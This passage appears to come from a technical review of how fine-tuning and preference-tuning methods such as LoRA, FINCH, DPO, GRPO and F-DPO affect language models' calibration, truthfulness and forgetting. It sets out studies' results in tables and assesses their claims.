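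**Conditional updates** change a model's weights only when it does not know an answer well enough. Somers and Kim (2025) tested this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification* by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more overconfident, while conditional updates made it more underconfident. They give no ECE in their summary, but note that conditional updates produced more evenly spread confidence scores, which are easier to correct afterwards. The method is simple enough for individual users to try, but it could worsen hallucination by concentrating training on unfamiliar facts, the kind that did most harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

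#### Multiple-choice and free-text answers

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed list of answers. Temperature scaling, ensembles and Laplace-LoRA all need a probability for each option, which a free-text answer doesn't readily provide. For free-text answers, a user could ask the model whether its answer is correct and apply one of these methods to the probability of "Yes". That should work in principle, but none of these studies tested it.

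Lin, Guan and colleagues went beyond fixed lists by testing written-out solutions to maths problems. For Qwen2.5-14B, calibration error over the reasoning was 12.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7 with temperature scaling, 7.1 with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8 with Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling lost most of its advantage here. These figures describe the reasoning text, so they don't show how much a user could trust the model's confidence in its final answer.

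### Confidence in other languages

Fine-tuning in one language can also affect a model's confidence in others. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three models on general collections of instructions and answers, mostly in widely used languages. They then tested the models on translated exam questions, in 42 languages on GlobalMMLU and 29 on MMLU-ProX, which offers up to ten options per question. The table gives average ECE in points before and after training on Tulu 3, one of these collections.

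| Model and test | Before | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GlobalMMLU | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-ProX | 4.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 15.0 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 14.3 | 16.3 | 14.8 |

Calibration worsened most in the smallest model. After training on another collection, OpenHermes, its ECE on GlobalMMLU was 31.7 points. Label smoothing reduced ECE in every case and never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

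Huang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning worsens calibration in every language. Their GlobalMMLU results support this, but on MMLU-ProX, Mistral's expected calibration error fell from 15.0 to 12.9 points after tuning, while its accuracy rose from 24% to 31%. Calibration can improve when a model's accuracy rises enough to match its added confidence.

Fine-tuning may make a model more confident in less widely used languages without making it more accurate. Yoruba, a West African language, was absent from the training data. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the Yoruba questions didn't change, but confidence rose. A user who fine-tunes in English and fits a temperature on English questions could therefore still have a model that is overconfident in Yoruba.

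## Does LoRA do less damage than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually reduces a model's general ability less than full fine-tuning does, but it doesn't reliably protect truthfulness or calibration. In one direct comparison, a LoRA model that had learned new facts lost about as much of both as a fully fine-tuned one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods.

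### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA makes a smaller and more constrained change to the model than full fine-tuning does, so it might disturb less of what the model already knows. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama 2 7B on programming and maths. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on about 110,000 programming questions and answers, that average was 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning.

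LoRA also learned less. The model solved 36% of new programming problems at rank 16 and 42% at rank 64, compared with nearly 50% after full fine-tuning. Only rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. In maths, LoRA's advantage in forgetting less almost disappeared. After sixteen passes through the data, the model averaged 56.7% on the forgetting tests with rank-256 LoRA and 55.9% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning offered the better balance of learning and forgetting in maths.

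*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so the difference wasn't only because LoRA learned less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. Plain LoRA also lost a substantial amount of general ability in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), but penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for general data recovered about 4 points.

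### Two hundred invented authors

None of those experiments measured honesty. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured it in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model. They trained the model on profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and tested it on reworded versions of the questions. In separate experiments, they trained the same model on university chemistry questions and on general instructions translated into Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain.

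The researchers used three tests of reliability. In TruthfulQA, the model answers multiple-choice questions on which many people hold a false belief. In HaluEval, the model is given a right answer and a hallucinated one and must identify the hallucinated one. This tests whether it can spot hallucinations, not whether it avoids producing them. To measure calibration, the researchers had the model state its confidence in its TruthfulQA answers from 0 to 100, then calculated the Brier score.

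The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points, with the Brier score multiplied by 100. A rise is an improvement in every column except the Brier score, where lower is better. General ability is the average of four standard tests. The Galician score is how often a judge model rated the tuned model's Galician at least as good as the original's, with ties adjusted so that 50% means no change. FINCH is Prashant and colleagues' own learning-rate schedule, explained below.

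| Training data | Method | New-task score (%) | General ability | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Full fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| | LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| | FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Full fine-tuning | 62.5 | −10.9 | −5.9 | −15.3 | +1.4 |
| | LoRA | 51.7 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 | +5.2 |
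| | FINCH | 65.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Full fine-tuning | 89.0 | −14.3 | −7.8 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| | LoRA | 90.5 | −13.4 | −10.7 | −8.2 | +12.7 |
| | FINCH | 90.0 | −2.4 | −4.0 | +6.7 | +3.3 |

LoRA preserved more general ability than full fine-tuning on all three datasets, and again when Prashant and colleagues repeated those tests with Llama 3 8B. Over the six runs, it lost 41% less general ability in total. It also did less harm to the model's ability to spot hallucinations. But with the invented authors, LoRA lost 2.5 points more on TruthfulQA than full fine-tuning did. That is a difference of about 20 answers out of 817, reported without error bars. This doesn't establish that LoRA is worse for truthfulness, but there is no sign that it helped. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that LoRA did little to stop a model forgetting facts as it learned new ones.

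The damage depended heavily on the data. Chemistry training cost the LoRA model less than a point on TruthfulQA, although it also learned less chemistry, gaining 22.5 points on the task against 33.3 with full fine-tuning. The Galician data was an ordinary instruction set in translation, and it still cost the LoRA model 10.7 points. A dataset doesn't have to be a list of new facts to make a model less truthful. (The full fine-tuning figures for Galician are less certain than the rest. Another method, FLOW, has exactly the same results on all three reliability tests, which may be a copying error.)

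The comparison may also be unfair to LoRA. Prashant and colleagues tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning, from 5e-6 (0.000005) to 1e-4, but only four for LoRA (2e-4, 2e-3, 2e-2 and 2e-1). In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, trained with rank-128 LoRA in batches of 16, scored 20.0% on a maths task at 2e-4 and 1.5% at 2e-3. If Qwen3-4B behaves similarly, only the lowest of the four LoRA rates was usable, and Prashant and colleagues didn't try a lower one. They also chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, so their results describe LoRA as a user might tune it for the task alone, and a more careful run might do less harm.

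### Lost accuracy or added confidence?

A fall in accuracy can raise a model's Brier score even if the model's stated confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 95%. A right answer has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, so each answer that changes from right to wrong adds 0.9 to the total. If accuracy falls by 13.9 points, the Brier score rises by 0.139 × 0.9 = 0.125, or 12.5 on the table's scale.

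On that assumption, the drop in accuracy would account for 12.5 points of the 14.7-point rise after full fine-tuning on the invented authors, and for 14.8 points of the 14.9-point rise after LoRA. The models may have kept their old confidence while giving more wrong answers. A user would still have an overconfident model, but the main problem would be that it had become less truthful.

By the same calculation, however, lost accuracy would explain only 2.3 of the 9.1 points with FINCH, so most of the remaining damage must be in the confidence scores. For LoRA on chemistry, lost accuracy would explain 0.5 of the 5.2 points. Full fine-tuning on chemistry raised the Brier score by 1.4 points, less than the 5.3 that lost accuracy alone would predict, which suggests that the model's stated confidence fell or followed its accuracy more closely.

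These estimates are rough because the models' confidence scores could have been lower than 95%, and their accuracy when asked for a confidence score could differ from their accuracy on the ordinary TruthfulQA test. All the reliability results also come from a single four-billion-parameter model.

### Calibration on the task itself

LoRA and full fine-tuning leave a model about equally calibrated on the kind of task it was trained for. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, trained to detect hate speech, and on smaller models trained to classify photographs of faces. Neither method had consistently lower calibration error, though LoRA's probabilities clustered more towards 0 and 1, a sign of slight overconfidence.

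*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that classifies text instead of writing it. The table gives ECE in percentage points for five tasks.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Is the review positive? | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 7.2 | 3.6 |
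| Do the sentences mean the same? | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 10.4 | 12.4 |

Only the difference on the third task is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the last task, full fine-tuning alone varied by 4.5 points between runs.

These studies measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed set of labels, on tasks it had just been fine-tuned on. They can't show what happens to stated confidence on unrelated questions, which Prashant and colleagues measured.

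### A learning rate that follows the loss

FINCH keeps the data and loss function the same but takes smaller training steps when the loss is high. Prashant and colleagues chose this because they calculate that steps taken then can cause the most forgetting. They define forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on its old tasks, and limit how much of it one step can cause.

The argument has three parts. A training step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, so the log-probability of any old answer can change only by an amount that depends on η and the size of the gradient. The gradient, in turn, depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the answers in the training data. Finally, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that gap to a multiple of the square root of the loss. Together these give

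forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where L is the loss on the current batch of examples and C₁ and C₂ are constants. When η is small, the first term dominates. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25 during training, its square root falls from 2 to 0.5. With a constant learning rate, an early step could therefore cause four times as much forgetting as a late one.

To keep the limit level, FINCH sets the learning rate at

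η = min( η(base) / √(L̄ + ε), η(max) )

Here L̄ is a running average of recent losses, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and η(max) caps the learning rate at 5e-5. With η(base) at 1e-5, the learning rate would be 5e-6 at a loss of 4 and 2e-5 at a loss of 0.25, and would reach the cap at a loss of 0.04.

On the invented authors, FINCH matched full fine-tuning's task accuracy to within 0.2 points and lost 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 13.9 for full fine-tuning. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, it reduced the total loss of general ability by 93%. Using a low learning rate throughout was much less effective. When Prashant and colleagues used the highest ordinary rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points, the Qwen model scored only 65.8% on the invented authors.

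Methods that give less weight to unlikely tokens also did poorly at teaching new facts. One of them, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token and τ is a constant. At τ = 1, a token with a probability of 0.01 counts for a ninetieth as much as one with a probability of 0.9. The name of an invented author's birthplace is also an unlikely token, so TALR limits the learning of new facts as well as the damage from fine-tuning. It scored only 62.5% on the task, compared with 53.5% for the original model.

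The mathematics supports FINCH less strongly than the experiments do. It gives an upper limit on forgetting, and the actual amount could be far lower. It also describes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a common training algorithm that divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so a high loss doesn't necessarily produce a large step. This may be why capping the gradient at a hundredth of its usual maximum only reduced the drop in general ability from 9.6 points to 8.3.

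The code for FINCH is public, but using it requires a training loop that resets the learning rate at every step. None of the experiments combined FINCH with LoRA.

### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

A constant change in learning rate can be enough when the task is a skill rather than a set of new facts. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tool for a request. The table compares two ordinary runs to self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers. General ability is the average of six tests, including the two in the last columns, and all figures are percentages.

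| Training | Tool task | General ability | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 65.0 | 71.8 | 47.9 |
| SFT, rate 1e-5, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 71.6 | 45.7 |
| SFT, rate 5e-5, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 |
| Self-distillation, rate 1e-5, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 46.9 |

The more aggressive SFT run answered an average of one more of the 97 tool questions than the gentler one, but lost almost ten more points on TruthfulQA. Anyone who chose between the two by task score would have picked the less truthful model. Testing general knowledge wouldn't have revealed the problem, since MMLU fell by only 1.3 points.

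The same pattern appeared when Joshi and colleagues trained the model on US bar exam questions. Even with settings chosen to balance learning and forgetting, SFT cut the TruthfulQA score from 47.9% to 39.3%, while the MMLU score stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

The drastic forgetting reported after SFT may be partly due to the training settings. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general ability. Joshi and colleagues produced a drop of 33.0 points by training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 128. With a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, the model learned more of the new task and its general ability rose slightly.

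Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already found something similar with three small models trained on medical calculations. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5e-6 gave averages of 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on general tests, compared with 53.4% and 69.2% at 1e-6. In a separate experiment on matching shopping searches to products, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one when the training answers contained only a final label, without written reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that short answers cause fewer disruptive updates because they contain fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

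Lin and colleagues' results also show how a low learning rate can skew a comparison with LoRA. On the medical task, LoRA scored only 26.6% at a learning rate of 5e-6 and 18.1% at 1e-6. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and people often forget to raise it. A LoRA model trained at 1e-6 may forget little because it has hardly learned anything.

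Smaller batches may help at low learning rates. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, smaller batches produced similar or better gains on the new task without extra forgetting, probably because the model updated more often in each pass through the data. But the best learning rate depends on the batch size. In the Gemma experiment, LoRA did best at 2e-4 with batches of 16 and at 1.1e-3 with batches of 128, so a user who copies a learning rate from someone else's recipe should copy the batch size too.

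The effect of the number of passes is less clear. Biderman and colleagues trained for up to sixteen passes and found that forgetting tended to get worse with time. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass at a low rate changed little, while at high rates the damage began early, so fewer passes wouldn't have prevented it. They also found that neither the loss on the new task nor the total distance the weights had moved distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones during training. The distance result weakens the idea that LoRA is safe because its update is small.

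Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then measuring the model's average score on tests of general ability. If the average has dropped by more than 2 points, the user tries a lower learning rate, and otherwise a higher one. This took four runs per task instead of 21 and found the best setting, or one close to it. Since a general average can hide a loss of truthfulness, a user who cares about honesty should include a test of it in the average and also check that test's score separately. They tested only full fine-tuning, so the 2-point threshold may not suit LoRA.

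### Rank and target layers

A lower rank generally means less learning and less forgetting, at least in Biderman and colleagues' programming experiments. But it isn't a dependable safeguard, since rank 16 led to slightly more forgetting than rank 64 in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with new facts. Ding and colleagues found that rank made little difference to accuracy or to fairness between social groups.

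Changing the rank can also change the effective size of each training step. Many users set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier α/r in LoRA's correction at 2. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that, under this rule and with an Adam-type algorithm, the best learning rate for a maths task fell from 1e-3 at rank 2 to 5e-4 at rank 16 and 1e-4 at rank 64. If α stays fixed, the multiplier shrinks as the rank grows, and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best learning rate then stays about the same. Someone who raises both the rank and α without lowering the learning rate may therefore train more aggressively than intended.

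Keeping α fixed may have a drawback. With α at 8, Shuttleworth and colleagues found "intruder dimensions" at every rank. These are strong directions in the tuned weights that the original weights lacked. Some LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones, and those LoRA models had many intruder dimensions. The researchers recommend setting α to twice the rank, especially at high ranks.

For learning a task, Thinking Machines Lab recommends applying LoRA to all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward networks. Applying it only to the attention layers did worse, even with the same number of trainable weights. But in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only the attention layers best preserved old facts. A user who wants only a new tone or format could therefore start with those layers and add the feed-forward networks if the model doesn't learn enough.

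### Averaging with the base model

Another way to limit the damage is to move the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

averaged weights = (1 − a) × base weights + a × fine-tuned weights

At a = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. Interpolating this way is especially easy with a LoRA model, because multiplying the adapter's correction by a has the same effect. The user can try several values of a without further training.

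Published results on averaging conflict. In Lin and colleagues' medical experiment at the higher learning rate, averaging raised general ability from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered task accuracy from 55.8% to 40.1%. Prashant and colleagues, who also set a at 0.5, found that averaging increased the damage in their experiment on invented authors. The averaged model scored 82.5% on the task but lost 19.9 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 13.9 for ordinary full fine-tuning, and its Brier score rose by 17.5.

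The choice of learning rate may explain this. Prashant and colleagues picked the rate that gave each method its best task score. Since averaging halves the change to the weights, that rule would favour a higher learning rate for averaging, so that the model would still retain what it learned about the authors after the halving. Lin and colleagues compared the methods at the same learning rate, which is closer to what happens when a user scales down an existing adapter. That user would probably recover some general ability and lose some performance on the new task, but Lin and colleagues didn't test whether truthfulness or calibration also recovers.

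## Which preference tuning methods preserve truthfulness and calibration?

No common preference tuning method reliably preserves both truthfulness and calibration. Ordinary DPO on general-purpose preference data often makes a model less truthful, and reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers tends to make it overconfident and unlikely to say "I don't know". Results are much better when the preferred answers are also the accurate ones, or when the reward depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches whether its answer is right. The data or reward therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

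### How far DPO can push a model

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ frozen copy)

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024) explains how DPO follows from this objective. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the frozen copy multiplied by exp(reward / β). Rearranging this gives the reward as β × log r(answer), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. Here r(answer) is the answer's probability now divided by its probability before training.

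DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It assumes that people's preference between two answers depends only on the difference in reward, and trains the language model to predict the recorded choices:

modelled preference = σ( β · [ log r(preferred) − log r(rejected) ] )

Loss = −log(modelled preference)

Users often set β to 0.1. Suppose training has widened the gap between the two logarithms to 20. The odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one are now e²⁰, or about 485 million, times what they were, but the modelled preference is σ(0.1 × 20) = 88%. The loss is still 0.13. Because most datasets record a single verdict on each pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum.

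A gap of 20 spread over a 200-token answer averages 0.1 per token, a slight change. If the answer is a single letter, the whole gap falls on one token, and a letter that started at 1% against its rival's 99% would end up millions of times more likely than the rival.

DPO can also make the preferred answer less probable. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Cal-DPO* when they trained a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. The preferred answers lost probability and the rejected ones lost more, so the model shifted probability to answers that were neither preferred nor rejected in the data. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 28.1% to 21.8%. Their method adds a penalty that pulls log r towards 1/(2β) for preferred answers and −1/(2β) for rejected ones, and it raised accuracy to 34.9%.

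"Calibrated" in Cal-DPO means that the rewards implied by the model's probabilities are on the same scale as the intended rewards. The paper distinguishes this from calibrated confidence in answers, and there is no evidence that Cal-DPO makes a model's confidence more reliable.

### How ORPO, KTO and GRPO differ

**ORPO**, or odds ratio preference optimisation, combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss:

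Loss = SFT loss on the preferred answer − λ log σ( log [ odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ] )

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's average probability per token, and λ weights the comparison. The SFT term raises the preferred answer's probability, which works against the decline that Cal-DPO was meant to fix. Training without a frozen copy of the model also saves memory.

**KTO**, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, doesn't need pairs of answers, because the user marks each answer as good or bad, as with a thumbs-up button. Training raises log r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones, relative to an estimate of how far the model has moved from the frozen copy.

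**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, doesn't need example answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The size of the push depends on the advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training keeps shifting the model's probabilities until all the answers in a group get the same score, so nothing keeps them at the point where they would match its accuracy. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected score instead of using the group average.

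### One model trained three ways

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these methods. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on data from the same 35,000 examples, for 1,600 updates each, then tested each resulting model on seven tasks. They measured confidence by the answer probabilities on the four tasks with fixed options, and by the probability of "Yes" on the other three (one maths, two trivia).

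| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly best on both measures of confidence. On average, ECE improved with both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO's AUROC clearly fell, so the averages don't support the abstract's further claim that both methods made the model's confidence less reliable.

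Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain has an ECE close to its error rate. This explanation fits most of the tasks, such as HellaSwag, where GRPO raised accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered ECE by 0.045. It doesn't fit the trivia questions without supporting documents, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 though accuracy hardly changed.

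The fall in DPO's AUROC came almost entirely from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average for the other six tasks was 0.812 before training and 0.811 afterwards. The model got only about 80 GSM8K problems wrong, so the AUROC for that task is fairly uncertain. The preference pairs for maths and trivia questions were also unusual because the rejected answer was an empty string. These pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer to no answer, rather than to a wrong one.

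#### Why graded doubt disappears

The evidence against GRPO and DPO is stronger in the detailed results than in the averages. Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows the two middle groups for the questions without supporting documents.

| Training | Fifth group: accuracy (%) | Fifth group: confidence | Sixth group: accuracy (%) | Sixth group: confidence |
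|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44 | 0.46 | 64 | 0.64 |
| GRPO | 44 | 0.01 | 67 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 42 | 0.29 | 62 | 1.00 |

The SFT model's confidence rose gradually with its accuracy. In the GRPO and DPO models, confidence jumped from low to nearly certain at around 50% accuracy.

For GRPO, the reward explains the jump. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time, and the model replies "Yes" to the self-check with probability q. If a correct reply earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the expected reward is

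0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so reward is highest when the model always says "Yes". For answers that are right less than half the time, reward is highest when it always says "No". The SFT loss on the same examples is lowest at q = 0.7.

The difference affects whether users can act on the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%. Qwen's developers had also finished that model's training with GRPO. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a user could choose how cautious to be.

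#### What the SFT result depends on

The training data covered the same tasks as the tests and included self-check questions about right and wrong answers, so the SFT model had practised the judgement that the tests used to measure its confidence. The experiment shows that SFT can teach calibration, but not that an ordinary fine-tune for tone or medical knowledge will preserve it. The SFT run also made only about one and a half passes through the data, so it avoided the overconfidence that comes from repeating a small dataset.

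For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained on the model's own correct answers. Training on the model's own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) supports ranking SFT above GRPO. SFT lowered ECE to about 0.07 on CommonsenseQA and 0.04 on a content moderation task, and the benefit extended to data unlike the training set. GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average but remained extremely overconfident. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, whereas the SFT models gave only a decision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

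### Repairing models that have already had DPO

Many downloaded chat models have already been through preference tuning. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace these models' overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their views would favour that answer 70 to 30. Preference tuning appears to push the ratio well beyond that. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

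They describe the problem as universal, but they can't establish that because they picked models with notably poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their own tests. So either preference tuning doesn't always do this much damage, or later training can undo it.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) aims to repair calibration by training the preference-tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. Regularised CFT also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and trains the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy.

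The table shows ECE for the three models whose developers had used DPO. The first figure in each cell is for new questions from the same sets, and the second is for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions absent from the training data.

| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
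| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

CFT also raised accuracy slightly in every case, and the Tulu model scored about as well as before on tests of how much people would like its answers. Temperature scaling achieved much of the improvement in ECE on familiar questions.

The CFT in the table is SFT on the answer letters. Xiao and colleagues tried adding the calibration penalty, found that it made little difference, and reported the results without it. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that SFT after reinforcement learning can restore calibration. CFT didn't cause overconfidence despite making five passes through a small dataset, possibly because its learning rate of 5e-6 is very low for LoRA.

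Regularised CFT raised the Tulu model's accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge. Xiao and colleagues explain its higher ECE with a theory that only models below some accuracy threshold can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for a real model, so users can't rely on the theory to choose a version. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, and nobody yet knows whether the repair works for free text.

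### Preferring the true answer

Preference data can also make a model less truthful, because people often prefer fluent, confident answers to correct ones. If a dataset marks a confident "Sydney" as a better answer than a plain "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, DPO trains the model to say Sydney.

Tian and colleagues (2023) ranked answers by factual accuracy and used the ranking for preference tuning. FLAME (2024) trained in several stages, with separate rewards for factual accuracy and for following instructions. Mask-DPO (2024) reduced the weight of the false parts of an answer.

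Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a simpler method, F-DPO. It needs only a label on each answer, true or hallucinated, and makes two changes. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. When a true answer is paired with a hallucinated one, it also subtracts a constant λ from the gap:

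Loss = −log σ( β · [ log r(true) − log r(hallucinated) − λ ] )

Chaduvula and colleagues used other preference pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. They trained seven chat models with 4-bit LoRA for three passes through 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini labeled the pairs, and a language model made extra hallucinated answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. After training, they counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy. The table gives the percentage of such answers. AlpacaEval is a separate set of 805 everyday requests.

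| Model | Held-out questions: original / DPO / F-DPO | AlpacaEval: original / DPO / F-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 / 8.0 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 1.8 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 / 30.2 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 / 23.8 / 8.2 | 2.0 / 2.4 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 29.0 / 15.4 | 2.0 / 2.9 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 / 40.0 / 30.0 | 11.0 / 15.0 / 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 / 9.2 / 6.8 | 2.3 / 1.3 / 1.1 |
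| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 / 14.2 / 11.6 | 4.4 / 6.2 / 4.5 |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models on the held-out questions and in six of the seven on AlpacaEval. F-DPO beat standard DPO in every model on the held-out questions. However, it made the smaller Gemma model worse than the original, although the abstract claims a consistent improvement over the original models. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO differed only slightly from the original models, doing better in some cases and worse in others.

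The factuality scores don't measure truthfulness alone. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so models trained with F-DPO may have partly learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, although its scores did agree well with people's on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). It also gave low factuality scores to answers that helped with harmful requests, for being illegal or unethical. Refusing such requests raised a model's score, so refusals may account for some of the improvement.

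TruthfulQA has fixed answers and avoids both problems. Chaduvula and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 14B on 500 of its questions and scored how often the model gave its highest probability to the one true option.

| Training | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| SFT | 37.1 |
| SFT on factually correct answers | 39.3 |
| Standard DPO | 47.2 |
| F-DPO | 58.5 |

SFT did worst here, even when all its example answers were correct. So although SFT gave the best calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment, it can still make a model less truthful on questions outside the training data.

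The first half of F-DPO swaps mislabelled preference pairs, which most users could do without changing any training code. In all five models where Chaduvula and colleagues tried it, standard DPO on the corrected pairs led to less hallucination than DPO on the original pairs. For Qwen2 7B, the hallucination rate was 17.6% instead of 23.8%, slightly below the model's 18.2% before DPO.

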